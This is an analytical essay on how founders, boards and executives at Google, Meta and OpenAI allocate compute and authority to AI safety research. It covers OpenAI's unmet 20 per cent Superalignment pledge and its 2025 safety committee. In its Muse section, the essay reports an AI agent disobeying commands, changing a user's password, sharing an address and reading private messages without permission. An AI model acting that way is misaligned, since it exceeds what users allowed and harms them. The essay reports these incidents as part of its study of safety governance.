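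Nest and Fiber both faced cuts in 2016, although Fortune (2016) listed them that July, along with the health company Verily, as the only Other Bets bringing in any money. Loon, the balloon project, had no such income but was a long-standing favourite of Page and Brin, and it survived. Former employees said Page had become frustrated with Fiber's slow progress, and one former adviser said he found it insufficiently "game-changing". A founder's enthusiasm seems to have protected a project better than revenue did, until the founder lost interest.

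Critics accused Page of giving in to investors, who were pleased that Alphabet's shares had risen 35 per cent since Porat's arrival. Because the founders had voting control, Page did not have to please investors to keep his job. But he still had reasons to care about the share price, since he owned a great many shares and the company paid much of its staff partly in shares.

Porat's defenders have a good case too. She said that the company still had to manage its expenses while pursuing long-term growth, and Teller denied that she had subjected the Other Bets to unwanted scrutiny. The Other Bets lost $865 million in the third quarter of 2016, an annual rate of about $3.5 billion, and Alphabet reported a loss of $4.8 billion for them in 2019. Her controls probably changed which projects received money more than they changed total spending.

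The best-known survivor is the self-driving car project, which became a company called Waymo in December 2016. In 2020, Waymo raised $2.25 billion in its first funding round with outside investors, including the investment firm Silver Lake and a Canadian pension fund. Alphabet closed Loon in 2021. Outside money makes a project less dependent on one founder's enthusiasm, but investors bought into Waymo because its cars may earn a great deal from fares. Work that serves only safety earns no such revenue, so a safety team that lost its founder's support could not easily replace it with outside investment.

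### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders wanted some control over their work to lie outside Google. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the laboratory in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform about as well as people across most tasks. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised them an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. The companies did not publish the names of the board's members, so outsiders could not judge whether it had any influence.

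DeepMind's leaders then negotiated for years for more independence. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks the month before. According to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, the options had included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. The founders argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

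This dispute was about who would have formal authority over DeepMind's most advanced systems, rather than the size of one year's budget. A non-profit structure could have given that authority to trustees with a duty to a stated purpose. They might have refused to let Google use a system they thought unsafe, even if Google had paid for it.

The trustees would still have needed Google's money. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, an article in The Verge, points out that Google was covering DeepMind's large losses. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million, and Google's group wrote off £1.1 billion of loans to it that year. If an independent DeepMind had refused to hand over a finished system, Google could have refused to fund the next one. To avoid that risk, the trustees would have needed income that Google could not withdraw, such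 as an endowment or a long-term contract for money and chips.

Google had reasons to refuse. It had bought the laboratory and paid its bills, and its directors would have had to explain to shareholders why the company should fund technology it might not be allowed to use. Trustees can also make mistakes, and they would have known less about the systems they controlled than DeepMind's scientists did.

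Singh reported that, after the talks, the plan was for an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives to review DeepMind's work. Such a board could still be useful, since executives can understand the technology and are senior enough to stop a project. But its members would work for the company that stood to profit from the systems they reviewed, which was the problem DeepMind's founders had wanted to solve.

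Neither Singh nor The Verge describes what Page or Brin thought of the proposal. They could have backed it as controlling shareholders, but the talks failed. Hassabis was also a founder, but he no longer owned his company, so he had prestige and a claim to be heard but no votes.

### Dividing the chips at Google

In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. Brain's researchers had pursued their own projects with little supervision, while DeepMind had more direction from the top. Researchers at Brain received credits to buy chip time, which varied in price with demand. They pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday, according to *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (Los Angeles Times, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg).

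The credits gave Brain's researchers control over small amounts of compute, and those with enough credits could run experiments that no manager had chosen. Google still keeps a pool of chips for individual researchers, but they run short when the company trains a large model, said Andrew Dai, a former researcher there. In 2024, by his account, one large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work. Researchers who want more chips now tend to propose short-term studies that could improve the next version of Gemini, Google's main AI model.

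Dai left to start his own company, so he has some incentive to describe Google as a difficult place to do research, and the project he could not pursue was capability research. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, works closer to safety as chief scientist at Goodfire. The company studies what happens inside AI models, which can help researchers detect when a model is not behaving as intended. McGrath said that researchers joined the work on language models because it brought compute and promotion, and because those who stayed out might get no chips. Under that system, a safety team would have reason to choose work that also improves Gemini, and chips would be hardest to get for experiments that serve only safety.

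Pichai decides the company's broad priorities. In Mint's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says company is giving up short-term cloud revenue*, he said that Google's decisions about compute start with what Google DeepMind needs to build the most advanced models. Google Cloud, which rents computing capacity to other companies, loses revenue as a result, even though it had more than $460 billion in unfulfilled contracts. But putting DeepMind ahead of paying customers does not necessarily help its safety researchers, who still have to compete with Gemini for compute.

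Pichai said that Google's current compute depends on decisions he made in 2024, so neither he nor a founder who intervenes can quickly add to it.

Brin sometimes overrides Google's formal process and moves compute to projects he considers important, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Pichai and the executives under him control that process. Brin presumably succeeds without needing to cast a vote because everyone involved knows that he and Page can replace the board Pichai answers to, and because many engineers respect his judgment.

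The same people said that Hassabis was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research, even though he had co-founded DeepMind and ran it. Noam Shazeer had a similar experience. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him back to work on Gemini, and less than two years later he told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He then left for OpenAI.

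Hassabis has also called Brin and Page's return to hands-on work "fantastic" and said it had helped secure the resources needed to train the largest models (Fortune, 2026). This praise is consistent with his frustration if the founders have mainly supported Gemini rather than research that might take many years.

Brin could move chips to safety research as easily as to any other work. If a safety team could not persuade a research executive, it might persuade him, and he could give it chips the same day. But nobody has publicly described him doing so, and his best-known message to staff suggests he had other priorities.

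### Brin's memo on "nanny products"

In February 2025, Brin sent a memo to hundreds of people at Google DeepMind about the race to build AGI. The Verge printed it in full in *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*. He thought the company could win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. Fortune (2025) reported that he recommended being in the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity". PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks* reported that he also told staff to trust users more and complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds".

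A filter blocks requests or answers, and a "punt" is an answer that avoids the question. Some filters prevent serious harm, for example by blocking help with making a weapon, while others stop a model from answering harmless questions about politics or medicine. Someone who cares a lot about safety can want fewer filters of the second kind. Brin was also writing about products in his memo, and he did not say how much compute or staff safety research should get.

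A controlling founder's stated views could still influence how managers divide resources between safety research and other work. Suppose a manager at DeepMind has a few spare chips and can give them either to a team testing whether a model deceives its users or to one making Gemini faster. If the manager has just read that a controlling founder wants more speed and fewer restrictions, giving the chips to the second team becomes easier to defend, even though no one has ordered it.

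Google released Gemini 2.5 the following month. For weeks, it did not publish a model card, the document that describes how a model works and its limitations and dangers, according to a CNBC article carried by NBC Los Angeles in May 2025. The company's haste may have had many causes, including competition from OpenAI, and there is no evidence that Brin's memo was one of them.

In August 2026, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, now runs it and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Before the change, Brin had again been working to motivate the staff, as he had after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle*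 (2026).

Hassabis said he wanted time to focus on "the big picture" because AGI was close. An Alphabet spokesperson said in The Standard's *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* that he will study how AGI could affect society and will have few people reporting to him. One source said senior leaders at Google Cloud welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment because they expected him to steer Gemini more towards products. The chairman of a division does not have the legal powers of a company's board. If Hassabis thinks safety research needs more chips, he will have to persuade Kavukcuoglu, Pichai or Brin.

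### Zuckerberg and Reality Labs

Zuckerberg has defended a long-term project from investors on a scale that Alphabet's founders never attempted. Reality Labs is the part of Meta that develops virtual-reality headsets, smart glasses and the metaverse, shared virtual worlds that Zuckerberg expected people to use for work and leisure. He renamed the company after the metaverse in 2021. Meta's annual reports show that Reality Labs had operating losses of $10.2 billion in 2021, $13.7 billion in 2022, $16.1 billion in 2023 and $17.7 billion in 2024, a total of $57.7 billion.

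In October 2022, Brad Gerstner, whose fund Altimeter Capital owned Meta shares, published an open letter asking the company to cut staff and limit its metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. Meta's share price fell by about a quarter in one day that week, after the company reported weak results and plans to spend more. Shareholders could have threatened to replace the directors at a company without a controlling founder. Because Zuckerberg controlled the vote at Meta, he could safely let Reality Labs lose even more in 2023 and 2024.

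The metaverse episode is the best evidence from either company for giving founders control of a long-term budget. It fits Fahlenbrach's finding that founders spend more on research than their successors, though few founders have gone so far. The sums are also enormous by the standards of safety research. If each of the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai counted at four AI developers costs $1 million a year, Reality Labs' 2024 loss would pay for all of them for about 47 years, though not for their chips. A founder who cared as much about safety as Zuckerberg cared about the metaverse could fund far more safety research than any developer is known to fund now.

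But Zuckerberg's protection of Reality Labs had limits. In January 2026, Meta began to lay off roughly a tenth of the division's staff and moved money from virtual reality towards smart glasses, which were selling better. Zuckerberg had changed his mind about what deserved the money, as Page had about Fiber; investors had not outvoted him.

### The decline of FAIR

Meta also had a laboratory for long-term AI research, but Zuckerberg did much less to protect it. The company, then called Facebook, set up the Fundamental AI Research unit, or FAIR, in 2013. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, ran it at first along the lines of Bell Labs, AT&T's research centre. Small teams could explore ideas that might never work, and they published much of what they found.

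FAIR's position weakened after late 2022, when Meta began to lay off 21,000 people, nearly a quarter of its staff. Zuckerberg called 2023 the "year of efficiency". Several former employees told CNBC that, as part of the savings, managers directed FAIR's researchers to work more closely with product teams. Gerstner had asked Meta to cut both its staff and its spending on the metaverse, but Zuckerberg agreed only to the staff cuts. Reality Labs had layoffs too, but its financial losses kept growing. A founder who resists investors on one project may have to satisfy them by saving money elsewhere, and other long-term research is an obvious place to cut.

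After ChatGPT's success, Zuckerberg and other executives became convinced that language models would transform the industry. They had less reason to support research that might not affect Meta's business, such as FAIR's work on drug discovery. From 2024, Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, oversaw both FAIR and the GenAI group, which built the company's Llama models and its AI assistant. People familiar with the matter said GenAI took more and more compute and staff from FAIR under Cox.

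Cox could settle that conflict himself because both groups reported to him. As head of products, he also had a reason to favour the group that built them. Kim Hazelwood, who helped oversee the team that managed computing resources for FAIR's researchers, was one of the people who might have argued for FAIR's compute. She left in early 2025 when Meta eliminated her role, and Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, announced her own departure two months later.

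Meta disputed this account. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company remained strongly committed to FAIR, and Pineau said exploratory research still had strong support. But FAIR continued to lose importance. In mid-2025, Zuckerberg reorganised the company's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs, and that October Meta cut about 600 jobs there, including some at FAIR. LeCun announced the next month that he was leaving to start a company.

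Most of FAIR's work was not safety research, so we can't infer from its decline how much safety research lost. But FAIR's work was vulnerable because it was slow, uncertain and often unrelated to the next product, and the same is true of safety research. Zuckerberg had enough votes to protect both FAIR and Reality Labs from investors, but FAIR's trouble came from executives inside the company who wanted its chips, and he agreed with their priorities.

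### Meta Superintelligence Labs and the Muse delay

Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman to lead the new organisation, with Wang in charge of developing models and Friedman in charge of AI products. They recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google with pay packages worth more than $100 million each. Tensions soon arose between the newcomers and Zuckerberg's longer-serving lieutenants, some of whom doubted that Wang could catch up with Meta's rivals, according to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's decision to pull the trigger on Meta's AI agent*.

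One of their main projects was Muse, an AI agent that can use apps and software on a person's behalf. It later came to run on Muse Spark, an AI model that Meta released in April 2026. Vishal Shah, the company's vice-president of AI products, said that by April Meta had a version of the agent it could have released. The company spent the following months on safety instead. In tests with employees, the agent had sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy things from fraudulent websites.

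Meta released Muse on 8 September, about five months after it had a working version. A week later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed the launch for several months to focus on safety and security (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). A safety research budget includes time in the schedule, and five months is a long time in a market where new AI agents appear every few weeks. Zuckerberg had enough control to accept the delay without asking investors.

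Zuckerberg could also decide when to end the delay. In August, an agent from Instinct, a company with 14 employees, was quickly becoming popular. Zuckerberg met Wang and Friedman and said that Muse was ready for release despite the risks, three people who knew about the meeting told The Indian Express. Two of them said that Wang and Friedman knew of safety concerns from recent tests, including a case in which Muse changed a user's password without permission. A Meta spokesperson denied that competition from Instinct had prompted the release and cited the months of delay as evidence of the company's care.

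Both accounts could be partly true. Meta may have fixed the worst problems by August, and a developer that waits for an error-free agent will never release one. After the launch, Muse gave a user's address to a seller without permission and read another user's private messages, but The Indian Express described the safety problems as few. By October, people had downloaded the app more than 6.6 million times. Outsiders cannot tell whether another month of testing would have prevented these incidents.

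The decision does show how much depended on Zuckerberg, who controlled the money, the schedule and the release. No one else in the company had a release veto, the power to stop a model from going out. Friedman had demonstrated Muse to Meta's directors in February, but The Indian Express does not report that they took part in the August decision, or that Wang or Friedman objected to it. Either man would have had to argue with his chief executive, who was also Meta's chairman and controlling shareholder.

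Zuckerberg thinks companies have strong enough commercial reasons to be careful. In his September post, he argued that people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, and that developers face heavy liability if their models cause harm. This argument should hold easily for Muse, because the people it harms are mostly users who can delete the app. Yet if the three people's account is right, Meta ended the delay because of the threat from a small competitor, while known problems remained.

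Zuckerberg also said that Meta was devoting most of its compute to serving users rather than to building AI that improves itself, and he suggested that other developers make the same commitment. This could slow the most dangerous kind of capability research, but it reserves nothing for safety research and could even reduce it. In the earlier example, a developer uses 30 of every 100 hours of chip time for customers and 5 for work that serves only safety. If it raises the customers' share to 60 hours and cuts everything else by the same proportion, that safety work falls to just under 3 hours. Zuckerberg could prevent this by setting a minimum for safety, but he could later lower it without anyone else's consent.

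## OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its compute, 2023 to 2024

A developer can also publicly announce a minimum for safety research. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. By May 2024, it had disbanded the team at the centre of that research, and people who knew the team's work said the team had never received close to a fifth.

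The board of a non-profit governed OpenAI, including its for-profit arm, and had the right to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder. Nobody at the company had voting control like Zuckerberg's. The team's main sponsor, Ilya Sutskever, was a co-founder, a director and the chief scientist, so probably few people at the company were better placed to get the promised chips.

### The wording of the pledge

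OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which also advertised for researchers. Sutskever would lead the new Superalignment team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to find out how to get AI systems that are much more capable than people to do what people intend. The methods of the time relied on people judging a model's answers, and people may not be able to judge the work of such a system.

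The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human at this kind of research, then use vast amounts of compute to have it do most of the research. First, the team needed a way to train such a system on tasks that people find hard to check, with other AI systems helping to evaluate the results. The team would then search the system's behaviour and inner workings for problems. Finally, it would deliberately train some models to misbehave and see whether its tests detected them. Every stage needed compute, and running the automated researcher at the end would probably need the most.

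OpenAI worded the promise in two ways. At the top of the page, it said it was starting a team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it would devote the same 20 per cent "over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, meaning the control of AI far beyond human ability. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. It said this work would add to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

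Leike seemed pleased with the terms. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes him as writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The actual amount depended on what OpenAI meant by 20 per cent of its compute.

### Four ways to count to 20 per cent

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, OpenAI has secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and its total doubles every year, reaching 800,000 in the fourth year. A chip-year is one chip running for one year.

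The promise could mean a fifth of the original chips for all four years, which would give safety research 20,000 chips each year, or 80,000 chip-years in total. It could also mean a fixed amount to use over the four years, equal to a fifth of one year's work by the original chips, or 20,000 chip-years. OpenAI could provide that amount by giving safety research 5 per cent of the original chips each year, or it could keep most of it for the end. The most generous reading is a fifth of all the company's compute, including chips it buys later.

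| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years | Share of all the company's chips in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 2.5% |
| 5 per cent of the 2023 chips a year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 0.6% |
| The same total, mostly in the last year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 | 1.8% |
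| A fifth of a growing total | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 300,000 | 20% |

The largest total is 15 times the smallest. The words "secured to date" count against the most generous reading, but outsiders could easily miss them. Shapira wrote in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* in July 2023 that the company would give the team 20 per cent of its compute. The South China Morning Post referred to compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could describe chips still to come. "Secured" is also unclear, because it might include capacity the company had ordered but not yet received.

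The team did not know which interpretation was correct. One person familiar with its work told Kahn that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20 per cent. The person said the company might have meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or "1% or 2%" for three years with the bulk in the fourth. The last was an example of a possible schedule, not an estimate of what the team received.

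### How far the team fell short

About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never had close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. His article gives no figure for what it did have. The team's regular quarterly budget provided far less than the promised share, and the company's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra "flex" compute. The team still published some research, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

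Whether this broke the promise depends on how the promise is read. If the team was due a fifth of the 2023 chips from the start, OpenAI clearly failed to deliver. If the team was due 5 per cent a year, it could have received 4 per cent and been only slightly behind, and Kahn's sources would still have been right that it got nowhere near 20 per cent. If OpenAI could leave most of the compute for the fourth year, which ends in July 2027, it could give the team almost nothing in 2023 and 2024 without breaking its word.

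There was a scientific case for leaving most of the compute until late, because an automated researcher would need far more chips than the early experiments. That was also a reason to approve the early experiments, since they would have used a small part of the total and the team was unlikely to build an automated researcher without them.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, saying they feared losing their jobs or vested shares, and most of what they described is hard to check. OpenAI did not reply to his questions, and neither did Bob McGrew or Mira Murati, the executives the sources linked to the refusals. But Leike made a similar complaint under his own name after resigning, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute.

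### The board's failed attempt to remove Altman

According to five of the sources, the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and he returned within five days. The directors' stated reasons had little to do with chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, later testified to a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight.

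Toner was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused the company of abandoning its non-profit mission. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Some of the testimony helps explain why the board was a weak protector of any budget, though the case was not about whether OpenAI had kept its compute pledge.

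Natasha McCauley, another of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in a recorded deposition that they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she had thought the non-profit structure could resist pressure from investors, but that it needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed. Directors in that position would have struggled to check a promise about compute, because they would have had to ask the executives who divided the chips how much the safety team had received and how they had counted it.

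The board also could not make its decision last. David Schizer, a specialist in non-profit governance whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a board oversees managers rather than doing their job, and that choosing and judging the chief executive is one of its most important duties. OpenAI's directors used that power when they dismissed Altman. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in response, Microsoft moved to hire Altman, and hundreds of employees threatened to quit, as Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) recounts. The board had full formal authority, but it had no practical way to run the company without the people who objected.

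Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman lost their seats, according to a 2024 letter to him from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. After that defeat, the board seems unlikely to overrule Altman's executives over a few thousand chips.

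Sutskever lost more than the other directors did. He had spent about a year gathering evidence about Altman's conduct and set it out for the board in a 52-page document, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. After the vote, he feared that the company would collapse, and he signed the staff's letter asking for Altman's return. He never went back to work at OpenAI, so Leike had to argue for the Superalignment team's compute without him. Some press reports said Sutskever was still leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to its work.

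One source, unlike the other five, said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The accounts are compatible if an early shortage grew worse. If this source is right, the team did not get the promised compute even while Sutskever, one of its leaders, was a co-founder, a director and the chief scientist. If the other five are right, the team's compute depended heavily on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues, which he lost in less than a week. He lacked the protection that Page and Brin had at Google, where they could fall out with every executive and still control the votes.

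### The end of the team

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike posted that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then told the rest of the team that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other jobs. The Mendocino Voice's account of Campbell's testimony dates the end of the team to late 2024, but Goldman and Kahn reported it in May 2024.

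Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and described a different approach to safety, with much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theories about how to control more powerful models in future. Two years later, Altman told the New Yorker more bluntly that his "vibes" did not fit much of the traditional AI-safety work (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*).

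This was partly a disagreement about science, and Altman and Brockman's position was defensible. Tests of an existing model can find real faults, while research on future systems may turn out to be about the wrong ones. But OpenAI had promised the compute for research on future systems. Executives who doubted the value of that research were deciding how much of the promised compute to deliver, and they could act on their doubts by refusing individual requests without announcing a change of policy.

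### OpenAI's defence

In July 2024, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to put 20 per cent of its computing resources into AI safety research. If the answer was yes, they asked what steps the company was taking, and if it was no, they asked for the actual percentage, so OpenAI could avoid giving a percentage by answering yes (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024).

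Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told US lawmakers that the company would uphold its promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Bloomberg reported no figure for the compute delivered so far. According to NDTV, Altman then posted that the company was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

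In OpenAI's defence, its original promise said that it expected many teams to contribute, so the Superalignment team was never entitled to the whole 20 per cent. The company had given itself four years, and less than one had passed when the team closed. It was also short of chips and turned down many other people who asked for them. Twenty per cent may have been too ambitious, since Anthropic put safety's share of its own research compute at only about 6 per cent in 2026.

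OpenAI could add that a team's work can continue after the team closes. It said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation. Safety researchers who work beside the people building a model can test it earlier and have a better chance of changing it. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the change but agreed that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

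This defence answers the charge that OpenAI owed one team a fifth of its compute, but it works less well against the charge that the company changed the promise's purpose. In 2023, OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and described the safety of current models as separate, existing work. Altman's 2024 version covered "safety efforts" of every kind. By that broad measure, the developer in the earlier example already gives safety 25 per cent of its compute, though only 5 per cent goes to work that serves safety alone. It could promise 20 per cent for "safety efforts" and keep its word without changing how it uses its compute.

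Altman's wording was also more generous in one respect. He dropped the limit to compute secured by July 2023, so taken literally, he promised a fifth of the total, however large it became. It seems unlikely that he meant to increase the commitment in a social media post, so the change probably shows how loosely the company used its own terms.

If other teams did receive the compute, OpenAI could have shown this by naming them and giving the chip-hours each had used. Some of that information might have helped competitors, but a single total for work on superintelligence alignment would have revealed little. OpenAI could have provided that total when the senators asked what steps it was taking.

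Moving people to other teams does not guarantee that they will continue the same research. Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. The company dissolved the team in late 2024 and let its members look for other jobs within the company. She testified that she could not find one that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, so she left.

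At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson asked Schizer whether a lack of money kept the company from pursuing any part of its mission. The non-profit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion by then. Schizer replied that it could have had more if the board had done its duty. The Superalignment team's obstacle, though, was always a lack of chips that the company already had and was using for something else, rather than a lack of money.

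### What the promise left out

OpenAI did not define which work counted towards the promise or the unit for measuring compute. It could have done so in one sentence, for example by promising a number of chip-hours for research on controlling systems more capable than people, excluding work on current products. Some work would still have been hard to classify, but the company could not have counted all its existing safety work.

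The pledge covered four years and set no interim targets, although OpenAI allocated its compute every quarter. In the invented example, even the lowest interpretation of the pledge amounts to 5,000 chip-years a year, or 1,250 a quarter. With a quarterly minimum, the team would have known by the autumn of 2023 whether it was behind, while Sutskever was still there to complain. Executives would have lost some freedom to move chips in an emergency, but a rule letting them postpone a quarter's share if they made it up within a year could have preserved most of that freedom.

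No particular person was responsible for delivering the compute. The announcement was published under the names of Leike and Sutskever, who stood to receive it. McGrew and Murati, who took part in the refusals according to Kahn's sources, were not named as authors. Altman was responsible for the company as a whole, but OpenAI did not say that he or anyone else would report on progress.

The team also had little recourse when its requests for compute were refused. Until November 2023, Sutskever could have raised a refusal with his fellow directors, though no public account describes him doing so. After that, the team had no member on the board. Going to the press was risky because departing staff had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about that provision and that OpenAI had never used it. More than two months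 after the team was disbanded, OpenAI told the senators that it would no longer enforce most such agreements.

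## OpenAI since 2025: executives who move compute and a committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's directors set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month the company disbanded the Superalignment team. OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee would only make recommendations to the full board and that Altman would be one of the four directors leading it. The committee can now stop a model's release. Executives still decide how much compute safety research gets, and the 2025 agreements that secured the committee's powers did not change that.

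### The 2025 agreements

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the non-profit the OpenAI Foundation. Its original plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, but OpenAI dropped it after the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened. Both agreed not to oppose the new plan if OpenAI met certain conditions. California's are in a memorandum that the office of the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises Delaware's, which are very similar.

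The Foundation's special class of shares gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. A two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's original plan. The Foundation owned 26 per cent of the company when the restructuring closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, the removal would have needed about nine-tenths of the remaining votes.

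Directors of a public benefit corporation must usually balance different interests, but on safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They must ignore the stockholders' financial interests, so a director could not defend the release of a dangerous model by saying that a delay would reduce sales. But the director could often justify the same decision by saying that sales pay for safety research, or that humanity is better off if a careful developer stays ahead of careless ones.

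The committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees the company's safety and security practices in developing and releasing models. The memorandum requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The committee can demand measures to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same regular information as the directors.

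### The missing power over budgets

Neither the California memorandum nor Delaware's summary lets the Foundation or the committee approve the company's budget, set a share of compute for safety research, or decide how many people work on it. Neither text contains the words "budget" or "compute". The memorandum requires the Foundation's written approval for six actions, including changing the mission, selling the company and creating new shares that can elect directors, but not for moving chips from one team to another.

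The Foundation does have one power over resources. The company must give it, free of charge, the staff, AI models, research and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use this clause to get engineers to check the company's claims. The Foundation might even ask for chips to run safety experiments, since the list of resources is open-ended. But the clause covers only support for the Foundation, so it would be a weak basis for ordering the company to give its own safety team more compute.

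The committee's approval right might also cover decisions to close a safety team or refuse it chips, since one could call these actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the right. In its September 2026 assessment of how OpenAI had kept the agreements, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to disclose the wording.

The power to stop a release can also force the company to spend money. Suppose a month's delay would cost OpenAI $200 million in sales, and $50 million of extra testing would satisfy the committee a month sooner. Executives who care only about profit would pay for the tests. The committee could also insist that the company monitor a model's behaviour after release, which uses compute for as long as the model runs. This power works well for testing and monitoring a particular model, but it does little for research on systems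 that don't exist yet, like the Superalignment team's, because the committee has no release to delay.

The company's board could set the safety budget itself, as any Delaware company's board can, but the directors with the clearest duty to safety cannot vote there.

### Two directors out of eleven

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano. Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models and will take no part in its matters involving OpenAI.

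Christiano's appointment addressed one of the attorneys general's conditions. Within a year of the restructuring, OpenAI needed a second director, besides the committee's chair, who would serve only on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreements, says OpenAI met this requirement, but "just barely". Delaware's version requires only two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board, which OpenAI now has. California's wording leaves some room for argument because it refers to a "current" director, and OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. Christiano was new, and none of the existing directors gave up a seat on the company's board.

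Kolter and Christiano are non-voting observers on the company's board. If the board discusses how much compute safety research should get, they can argue for more, but only the other nine Foundation directors can vote. This overlap also weakens the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors, because nine of the eleven people making that decision would be judging their own board.

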